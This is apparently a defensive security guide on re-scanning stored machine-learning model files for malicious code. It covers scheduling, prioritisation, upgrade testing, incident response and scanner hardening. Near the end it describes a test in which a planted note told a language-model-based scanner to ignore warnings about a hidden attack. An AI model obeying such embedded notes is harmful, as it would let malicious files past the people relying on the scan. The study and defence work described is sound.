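Some malicious files may have no saved list of imports. In tests by Digregorio and colleagues, Hugging Face's pickle scan didn't recognise pickle files with certain extensions, so it would have had no imports to save. A pipeline must not treat a missing list as an empty one, because an empty list would pass every new rule.

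The same approach works for other formats if the pipeline saves the right facts:

| Change | Is re-evaluation enough? |
|---|---|
| New function on a pickle denylist | Yes, with a complete list of imports |
| Function removed from a pickle allowlist | Yes, with a complete list of imports |
| New rule about how a file uses a function | Only if the pipeline saved the function's arguments |
| New rule for chat templates | Yes, with a copy of the template |
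| New check for bytes after a GGUF file's last tensor | Yes, with the file size and the position where the last tensor ends |
| Fix to how the scanner reads files | No |
| Support for a new format or type of archive | No |

Templates and file sizes take up very little space. An organisation that had saved them could have checked all its GGUF files for both signs of the Mir2k attack without reading any weights.

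### Expiry dates for verdicts

An expiry date makes the gate reject a verdict after a fixed time, even if no trigger has fired. I know of no established rule for model files, but there are precedents for container images. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Scanning Requirements for Containers* (2021) allowed cloud providers to run only containers whose images they had scanned within a 30-day window, and required them to monitor each unique image to ensure this. FedRAMP is introducing new requirements and moved this rule to its legacy documentation on 24 June 2026.

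Software can enforce such a limit. Kyverno's *Require Image Vulnerability Scans* is a sample policy for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers. It checks for a signed scan record in Cosign's format and requires the scan to have finished within the past week (168 hours). The sample is set to only report violations, so an administrator who wants to block them has to change that setting.

Kyverno's policy checks the age of the scan but not the age of the rules. An image scanned yesterday with a six-month-old database would pass. For model files, the gate should check both, and a record without a rules version or date should count as stale.

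If the pipeline reliably tracks scanner and rules versions, an expiry date on scan results adds little for a scanner with fixed rules. It mainly guards against missed triggers, so 30 days is probably short enough. Expiry matters more for a cloud scanner whose maker changes the rules without notice, where a limit of a day or a week is safer.

Large cloud companies also stop re-scanning container images that nobody uses. AWS's *Configuring the Amazon ECR re-scan duration* and Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* give their limits, and Google Cloud has a similar one:

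| Company | Which images it keeps checking | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Uploaded or in use within 14 days, by default | It marks them as expired and closes their findings |
| Microsoft | Uploaded or downloaded within 30 days | It keeps the old results but doesn't update them |
| Google Cloud | Downloaded within 30 days | Their results become stale, and it later archives them |

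Microsoft cut its limit from 90 days to 30 on 10 November 2025 as a temporary change, but it now scans images within that limit every day. Such a limit is a reasonable way to save effort, as long as the gate doesn't rely on the old results. With AWS's approach, a badly designed gate could wrongly pass an image that has no open findings only because AWS no longer checks it.

Old files also need a new scan before anyone uses them again. Google Cloud starts a scan when someone downloads an old container image, but the results can take up to 24 hours to update, and the image may already be running by then. If a model file could run code when loaded, the pipeline should finish scanning it before letting anyone load it.

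### How long a full re-scan takes

If every worker is busy all the time, the time for a full re-scan is:

*time* = *number of files* × *seconds per file* ÷ *number of workers*

Suppose an organisation has 50,000 model files and 20 workers, and ModelScan takes 14.3 seconds per file, as in eBay's tests. The scans would take 50,000 × 14.3 ÷ 20 = 35,750 seconds, or about 9.9 hours. Other scanners would give very different results:

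| Scanner | Seconds per file | Time for 50,000 files with 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 14.3 | 9.9 hours |
| ModelAudit | 0.96 | 40 minutes |
| Fickling | 0.065 | 2.7 minutes |
| ModelShield | 17.8 | 12.4 hours |

The first three figures are medians, which can understate the total time because a few slow files may take up much of it. Ali and Case report a median of 12.34 seconds for ModelShield, but calculate that one copy can process about 4,856 models a day, an average of 17.8 seconds each. A plan based on the median would have predicted 8.6 hours instead of 12.4. ModelShield also can't handle files larger than 5 GB.

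The estimate for ModelScan is probably too high. In Ali and Case's tests, ModelScan finished 90% of models within 4.46 seconds each. Lan and colleagues ran only two workers at a time, so their figure may not apply to 20 workers, which may slow each other down if they share one machine. An organisation should time a few hundred of its own files before it sets a re-scanning schedule.

Downloading the files can take longer than scanning them. If the average file is 4 GB and each worker has a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the average download takes 32 seconds. A worker that downloads a file and then scans it would need 46.3 seconds per file on average, and the full re-scan would take about 32 hours. With connections ten times as fast, it would take about 12 hours. Workers should therefore be close to the storage, and for large files a faster network may help more than a faster scanner.

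Some files will also need a second scanner. If ModelScan returned no verdict on 21% of the files, as in the tests by Qin and colleagues, about 10,500 would still need one. ModelAudit could scan these in a little over eight minutes, not counting downloads, but people would then have to investigate its false alarms.

Even a 32-hour re-scan is manageable for picklescan, whose releases are usually weeks apart. If a scanner updated daily, each re-scan would still be running when the next update arrived, so the organisation would need to add workers or use re-evaluation for most updates.

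Expiry dates add a smaller, steady load. With a 30-day limit, the pipeline has to scan about 1,667 of the 50,000 files each day, which takes 20 minutes at 14.3 seconds per file. A one-week limit raises the daily scanning time to about 85 minutes. Both figures assume the expiry dates are spread evenly. After a full re-scan, most verdicts would expire on the same day, so the pipeline should renew some early.

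### Which files to scan first

Scan order matters because a malicious file can do harm while it waits. Suppose that each hour of delay for a file adds an expected harm *h*, and that scanning the file takes *t* hours. If a worker scans file A before file B, B waits an extra *t*<sub>A</sub> hours, which adds harm of *h*<sub>B</sub> × *t*<sub>A</sub>. The opposite order adds *h*<sub>A</sub> × *t*<sub>B</sub>. Scanning A first is better when *h*<sub>A</sub> ÷ *t*<sub>A</sub> is greater than *h*<sub>B</sub> ÷ *t*<sub>B</sub>. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring files in the queue, so the worker should start with the highest value of *h* ÷ *t*. With 20 workers, this order is good but not always optimal.

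The expected harm depends on three things:

*h* = *chance that the new scan finds an attack* × *loads per hour* × *damage from one malicious load*

The chance that a re-scan finds a new problem depends mainly on the file's format and publisher. An update to pickle rules can't find anything new in a safetensors file, and a file from an unknown account is more likely to be malicious than one from an established company. The number of loads measures use. The damage depends on exposure, meaning the passwords, data and other systems that an attacker could reach from the machine that loads the file.

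Nobody knows these values exactly, but rough relative scores are enough to sort a queue. The following example uses invented scores for an update to pickle rules and assumes that every scan takes the same time:

| File | Chance | Loads per day | Damage | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file from an unknown account, on a production server | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Pickle file from a well-known company, on a production server | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
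| Pickle file from an unknown account, on an isolated test machine | 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Pickle file from an unknown account, in an archive | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safetensors file on a production server | 0 | 500 | 10 | 0 |

The most heavily used file comes last because this update can't change its verdict, and the pipeline can skip it altogether. The archived pickle file still needs scanning, but the pipeline can do it after the others, as long as the gate checks the file before anyone loads it.

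AWS already collects the kind of information such a ranking needs. For each finding in a container image, AWS shows when the image last ran and how many copies are running, and updates this at least once a day. AWS provides these figures to help customers decide which problems to fix first, but they would work equally well for ordering scans.

Counting loads per day can underestimate use. A server that never reloads its model would score zero, although an attack in the chat template could still be affecting every conversation. The pipeline should count a running model as in use, along with any file whose use is unknown.

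Scanning the riskiest files first greatly shortens their wait. If 2,000 of the 50,000 files account for most of the risk, 20 workers can scan them in the first 24 minutes at 14.3 seconds per file. In random order, those files would wait about five hours on average.

New downloads should go to the front of the queue. The gate blocks them from loading until they have a verdict, so they pose little risk while they wait, but people can't work with them. If they joined the end of the queue during a full re-scan, someone could wait almost ten hours for a scan that takes 14 seconds. The wait at the front is short because one of the 20 workers finishes a file every 0.7 seconds on average. An attacker could upload thousands of files to delay the re-scan, so the pipeline should reserve some workers for old files.

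## How re-scanning is operated day to day

A pipeline can re-scan files automatically, but people have to decide what to do when a verdict changes. Many changes arrive together after a scanner upgrade, so it helps to know which verdicts will change before the gate starts using the new version.

### Testing a scanner upgrade

The team runs the old and new scanner versions on the same files while the gate continues to use the old one. Some of these files come from a fixed test set of malicious and harmless files whose correct verdicts the team already knows. The results on this set show whether the new version misses any malicious files that the old one detects. The other files are a random sample of the inventory, used to check how the new version treats the organisation's own models.

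The benchmark that Lan and colleagues built at eBay is a good template for the fixed set. They hashed each of the 170 files before scanning so that any later change could be detected. They labelled the files by how they had made them, not by what the scanners reported, and kept the raw output of all 510 scans. The files are public, so an organisation can start with them, but it would have to add examples in any other formats it uses, such as GGUF and Keras.

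If a scanner is tested only on harmless files, a change that makes it worse can look like an improvement. When Qin and colleagues switched DITTO to the language model GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, but its false alarms fell from 7 to 3. Verdicts can also change when the rules stay the same. In another experiment, the researchers removed the step that shortens DITTO's record of a file before the language model reads it. False alarms rose from 7 to 50, and eight files no longer received a verdict.

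The random sample usually reveals widespread false alarms but can easily miss rare changes. If an upgrade changes a share *p* of all verdicts, the chance that a sample of *n* files shows no change is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 files and a *p* of 0.3%, that chance is 5%. So even if the sample shows no changes, about 150 verdicts could still have changed in an inventory of 50,000 files. If one of the 50,000 is malicious, the sample has only a 2% chance of including it.

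The team then lists every file whose result differs, including changes to and from an incomplete scan:

| Old result | New result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Flagged | New detection or new false alarm | Investigate at once if anyone uses the file |
| Flagged | Clean | Corrected false alarm or lost detection | Keep the file blocked until someone knows why the finding disappeared |
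| Clean or flagged | Incomplete | The new version, or a library it needs, can't read the file | Treat it as a fault in the upgrade |
| Incomplete | Clean or flagged | Parsing fix or support for a new format | Treat it as the file's first verdict |
| Flagged | Flagged for another reason | Changed rules | Read the new finding |

Every change needs an explanation, but many changes will have the same one. If a new rule flags 40 YOLO models, an analyst can study one closely and then check that the other 39 use the same function in the same way. If a scanner's verdicts vary between runs, the team should run each version several times so that it doesn't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the upgrade.

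The team can switch versions once it has explained the changes and the new version still flags every malicious file the old one did. If the new version misses something the old one caught but detects an attack already in use, it is safer to run both for a while and block whatever either one flags.

Scanning 170 test files and 1,000 sampled files with both versions would take 20 workers about 28 minutes, even at the 14.3 seconds per file that eBay measured for ModelScan. Explaining the changes in results takes longer, and the new rules protect nobody in the meantime. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01*, an order from the US cybersecurity agency to other federal agencies, required them to update the signatures of their vulnerability scanners within 24 hours of each release. A day is a reasonable target for model scanners too, though the directive wasn't written for them. If the test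 takes longer than that, the new version can start scanning the riskiest files before the test ends, and the gate can block anything that version flags.

### When a model in production changes from clean to flagged

Suppose the new version flags a pickle model for importing a function that can run commands, and the model has run on production servers for months.

An analyst first checks that the flagged hash matches the file on the servers, then looks at how the file uses the function. ModelScan and picklescan report only the name of the import, which often isn't enough to tell whether the file is malicious. Qin and colleagues describe a harmless YOLO11 model that used getattr only to retrieve part of its own detection module. They also describe a malicious model for which DITTO recorded 258 steps. The two that mattered were importing Python's eval function, which runs text as code, and calling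 it on code the attacker had written. An analyst who sees those two steps can confirm the alert in minutes.

Running the file in isolation is less conclusive if nothing happens. The fake Privacy Filter repository that HiddenLayer found contained a script that fetched its command from a public web page, so the attacker could change the command without editing the repository. The malware it eventually installed also checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine. An analyst who ran the script weeks later might have seen it behave differently than it did on a victim's computer, or do nothing at all.

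If confirmation will take more than a few minutes, the team should block new loads first, since a block is easy to lift. It should also make sure no server reloads the suspect file when it restarts.

Next, the team uses the inventory to find every copy of the file, including derived copies, and the gate's log to find every process that loaded it. Searching by hash alone may miss related files, because attackers reuse code with small changes. HiddenLayer found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. The script had a different hash but fetched its command from the same web address, so a search for the address would have found both versions.

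Any machine that loaded a confirmed malicious pickle file may be under the attacker's control. HiddenLayer advises isolating and wiping Windows computers that ran the fake Privacy Filter script instead of trying to clean them. The malware deleted its own scheduled task seconds after using it, so a machine that looks clean may still have been compromised. HiddenLayer also recommends searching old network records for connections to the attacker's addresses, which can reveal machines the team missed. The team should copy the logs it needs before wiping anything.

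The team then uses a different machine to replace every password, key and token that the affected machines could reach. It also ends any login sessions those machines could reach, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker in without a password or a second factor.

After a breach, it is important to revoke all the old credentials at the same time. Attackers broke into the project behind the container scanner Trivy in early 2026, and its maintainers took several days to replace their credentials. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials as they appeared. This may explain how they struck again on 19 March.

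Finally, the team restores the service on a clean machine with a safe version of the model. The previous revision may contain the same code, so the team should scan it with the new scanner version or, better, switch to a safetensors copy from a publisher it trusts.

If the alert turns out to be false, the team lifts the block, records why, and reports the mistake to the scanner's maker.

### When a flagged file comes back clean

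A change from flagged to clean is less urgent because the gate is already blocking the file, so waiting is only an inconvenience. The file should stay blocked until someone learns why the finding disappeared.

The scanner's release notes may show that its maker deliberately removed a rule that caused false alarms. The analyst then needs to check that the earlier alert on this file was one of them. If the release notes don't mention the rule, the alert may have disappeared because of a fault.

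A scan result can also change because the scanning service drops an engine, even if the file and the detection rules stay the same. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared VirusTotal's reports on the same Android apps on two dates about six weeks apart. In between, VirusTotal had dropped some engines from its reports on two malicious apps that those engines had correctly flagged. The study found that this changed the accuracy of every method that counted detections. A team that uses VirusTotal should therefore save the name of each engine that flagged a file, not just the number of detections. An engine's earlier warning remains valid even if the engine is missing from the next report.

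### Who may approve an exception

An exception lets a program load a file despite a finding or a missing verdict. The person who wants to use the model should not approve the exception.

A security analyst can approve the exception for a confirmed false alarm, because what the file does is a technical question. If nobody can explain the finding, or no scanner can read the file, someone has to decide how much risk to accept. That decision belongs to the person responsible for the systems and data that the file could harm, with advice from the security team.

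An exception should cover one content hash, one finding and a named set of machines. It then lapses automatically if the file changes, a scanner reports something new, or someone wants to load the file on another machine. Users of Trail of Bits' Fickling can make a much broader exception by adding an import to the allowlist. This permits the import in every file, including future files from strangers, until someone removes the entry.

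Exceptions also need an end date. A week is reasonable for an unexplained finding, because someone should already be investigating it. An exception for a confirmed false alarm can last until the next scanner release, when the team can check whether the scanner's maker has corrected the rule. These periods are matters of judgement, and they should be shorter for a model with access to sensitive data.

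### How many false alarms to expect

Malicious models are rare, so even a fairly accurate scanner produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 pickle files, one of them malicious, and a scanner that detects it:

*false alerts* = *harmless files* × *false-positive rate*

Qin and colleagues found that picklescan flagged 25.1% of one set of harmless models, and that DITTO flagged 0.7% of another. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, these rates lead to very different amounts of work:

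| False-positive rate | False alerts | Chance that a given alert is correct | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1% | 2,510 | 1 in 2,511 | 418 hours |
| 0.7% | 70 | 1 in 71 | 12 hours |

On the benchmark that both scanners processed, picklescan's rate was 28.7%, which would mean about 2,870 false alerts. The real number depends on the organisation's models and would be higher for an organisation with many YOLO files.

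Even if the scanner flags only 0.7% of harmless files, about 99% of its alerts are false. For half of the alerts to be correct, it could flag only one harmless file in 9,999, or 0.01%. An analyst who has just dismissed 60 false alerts may not look carefully at the next one.

Reviewing only new flags makes the work manageable after the first full review. Suppose the old version flagged 2,510 files, and the new version flags 30 more and drops 10 of the old ones. Checking the 30 new flags takes an analyst five hours, while checking all 2,530 current flags would take 422. The ten dropped flags need a separate check for lost detections.

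This shortcut relies on the first review. If an analyst wrongly dismissed the malicious file, or nobody finished the review, the file stays on the old list and is never shown for review again. The shortcut can also miss a new problem in a file that was already flagged. For example, a YOLO model might have an old, dismissed warning about getattr, and a new scanner version might also find a call that runs commands. A program that compares only verdicts would show the analyst nothing, because the verdict is "flagged" both times. Comparing the individual findings would reveal the new call.

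Each dismissal should also apply to one finding in one file, not to a whole rule. If a team ignores every getattr warning because the first 50 were harmless, attackers can use getattr without anyone investigating. It is also worth rechecking a small random sample of old dismissals after each upgrade, preferably with a different analyst.

### When scanners disagree

Using several scanners adds detections, but it can also add false alarms. If a team blocks a file whenever any scanner flags it, the combined false-positive rate is at least that of the worst scanner and at most the sum of all the rates. With three scanners at 5% each, the combined rate is 5% if they all flag the same harmless files and 15% if they all flag different ones. If their mistakes are independent, it is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 14.3%. Among 9,999 harmless files, the team would then block about 1,426, compared with about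 500 using one scanner.

A team could instead require two or more scanners to agree. Lan and colleagues tested only the first rule below, but the overlaps between their scanners' results show what the other two would have done:

| Block a file if | Malicious families blocked (of 70) | Harmless families blocked (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three scanners flags it | 70 | 60 |
| At least two flag it | 70 | 50 |
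| All three flag it | 12 | 0 |

In this collection, the two-scanner rule removed ten false alarms and missed no malicious files. It missed none only because at least two scanners could read and flag each malicious file. The same rule would have approved the TFLite model that Chhabria describes, because only ModelAudit flagged it.

When several scanners vote on a file, the best number of votes to require can also change. *Maat* tested rules that label an Android app malicious if a fixed number of VirusTotal's engines flag it. The rules' accuracy fluctuated within four months, especially for recent malware. VirusTotal did not re-scan its stored apps unless a user asked, so some of the votes came from old scans.

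Finding out why scanners disagree is better than counting how many flagged the file. Often they only appear to disagree because some of them don't support the file's format, as in the .skops tests by Digregorio and colleagues. The team should discard those scanners' results first. If only one of the remaining scanners flagged the file, the analyst looks at its finding and checks whether the others have a rule for it. If they don't, their clean results aren't evidence against it. If they do, the analyst compares how each scanner read the file, since one may have stopped early or opened a different part of an archive.

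*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study from the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, supports using more than one method. Nice examined whether static scanning is reliable enough to decide which outside pickle models an organisation may add to its internal registry. Nice saved models in three common ways, left some unchanged as a baseline, and inserted code into others using several groups of high-risk pickle instructions. Nice then inspected the files without loading them, using four tools: Fickling, ModelScan, picklescan and Python's pickletools module, which only lists a file's pickle instructions.

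The tools could detect inserted code, but some flagged too many of the unchanged models, while others missed poisoned files saved in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is brittle. Nice built the poisoned files for the test, so the results show that tools can miss such files but don't measure how often real attackers exploit these gaps.

Adding more static scanners doesn't remove the limits of static scanning, so Digregorio and colleagues, like Ali and Case, suggest adding tools that monitor what a model does.

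### Protecting the scanner itself

Scanners read files that attackers may have built, so attackers can use flaws in a scanner to get into the organisation. In July, August and November 2026, ClamAV (2026) announced fixes for 25 numbered flaws in its 1.5 series. Some let a crafted file crash the scanner, keep it running forever or fill its temporary storage. Others let a file corrupt the scanner's memory, which can sometimes allow an attacker to run code.

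Many of these flaws involve Windows programs, documents or email, but an attacker can put such files in a model repository. Two of the flaws fixed in August were in the code that reads ZIP archives, the usual container for PyTorch models. Both first appeared in version 1.5.0, so upgrading from the 1.4 series introduced them. Another flaw was in the code that writes log messages, where text from a hostile file could corrupt memory.

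Specialised model scanners have similar problems. Cisco built a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of malformed files, to test its own model scanner. Two kinds of malformed pickle file crashed the scanner, and Cisco changed it to continue after unexpected input. The fuzzer is public, so organisations can use it to test other scanners and add any file that crashes one to their fixed test set.

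Because nobody can find every such flaw in advance, scan workers need the isolation described earlier. In the strictest form, the pipeline runs each scan in its own container and deletes the container afterwards. The container has read-only access to one model, runs without administrator rights and has limited disk space. The service that receives the result should treat it as untrusted text, accept only the expected fields and record a crash as an incomplete scan.

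Scanners that use an online language model need a network connection, so the part that calls the language model should run in a separate container that never opens the model file. The model file can also contain text written to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tested this by hiding an attack among more than 800 harmless steps, with a note telling the language model to ignore warnings. DITTO still detected the attack, but the test was preliminary and a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

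Attackers can also tamper with the scanner before the organisation installs it. On 19 March 2026, the attacker in the Trivy case published a malicious version, 0.69.4, and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to code that stole credentials. A tag can be moved to different code, so people who used an old tag could receive the malicious code without choosing to upgrade. OSV recommends referring to such add-ons by their full commit identifier instead.

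Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* reports that the company, which makes Trivy, contained the attack the same day. An organisation that tested new versions in isolation for a day before using them would probably have avoided the compromised version, 0.69.4. A scanner without access to passwords or a network would have had little to steal and no way to send it.

### Measuring whether re-scanning works

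Four measures show most of what a team needs to know:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Files with a completed scan by the current scanner version and rules ÷ all files in the inventory | It leaves out files that are missing from the inventory |
| Verdict age | Time since each file's last completed scan | A low average can hide a few very old verdicts |
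| Incomplete rate | Incomplete scans ÷ all attempted scans | It looks better if the team doesn't count unsupported formats |
| Exposure window | Time from a malicious file's first clean verdict until the gate blocks it | The team can calculate it only for files it has caught |

Coverage can fall because the team has found files it had missed. If 47,500 of 50,000 files have current verdicts, coverage is 95%. If the team then finds a forgotten store of 5,000 unscanned files, coverage drops to 86%, even though the organisation now knows about more of its files. The team should therefore report how often it searches for new files alongside coverage. According to GovWin IQ's *CISA Sets Deadlines for Agency Cybersecurity Vulnerability Detection Efforts*, CISA's directive required federal agencies to search their networks for devices every 7 days and scan them for vulnerabilities every 14 days.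 A weekly search for model files would be a sensible starting point.

The age of the oldest verdict on a file in use is more informative than the average verdict age. The incomplete rate is most useful when the team calculates it separately for each format and scanner version, because a sudden rise after an upgrade usually means the scanner can no longer read something.

The exposure window is easiest to understand as a sum of delays. In this invented case, a malicious pickle file passes its first scan, and a later release detects it:

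| Event | Time | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The file receives a clean verdict | 2 February, 09:00 | – |
| The scanner's maker releases a rule that detects the file | 3 April, 09:00 | 60 |
| The team finishes testing and switches to the new version | 6 April, 09:00 | 3 |
| The re-scan reaches the file and flags it | 7 April, 21:00 | 1.5 |
| The gate blocks the file | 7 April, 23:00 | 0.1 |

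The exposure window is 64.6 days. If programs load the file 20 times a day, that is about 1,290 loads, about 90 of them after the rule is available. Scanning the riskiest files on the day of the release could remove most of the last 4.6 days, but re-scanning with this scanner could not shorten the first 60 because the rule is not yet available then.

The last few days can still be the most dangerous, because other attackers may have learned the method from the new rule. The block also doesn't stop servers that are already running the file, so the team should record separately when it shut down the last of those servers.
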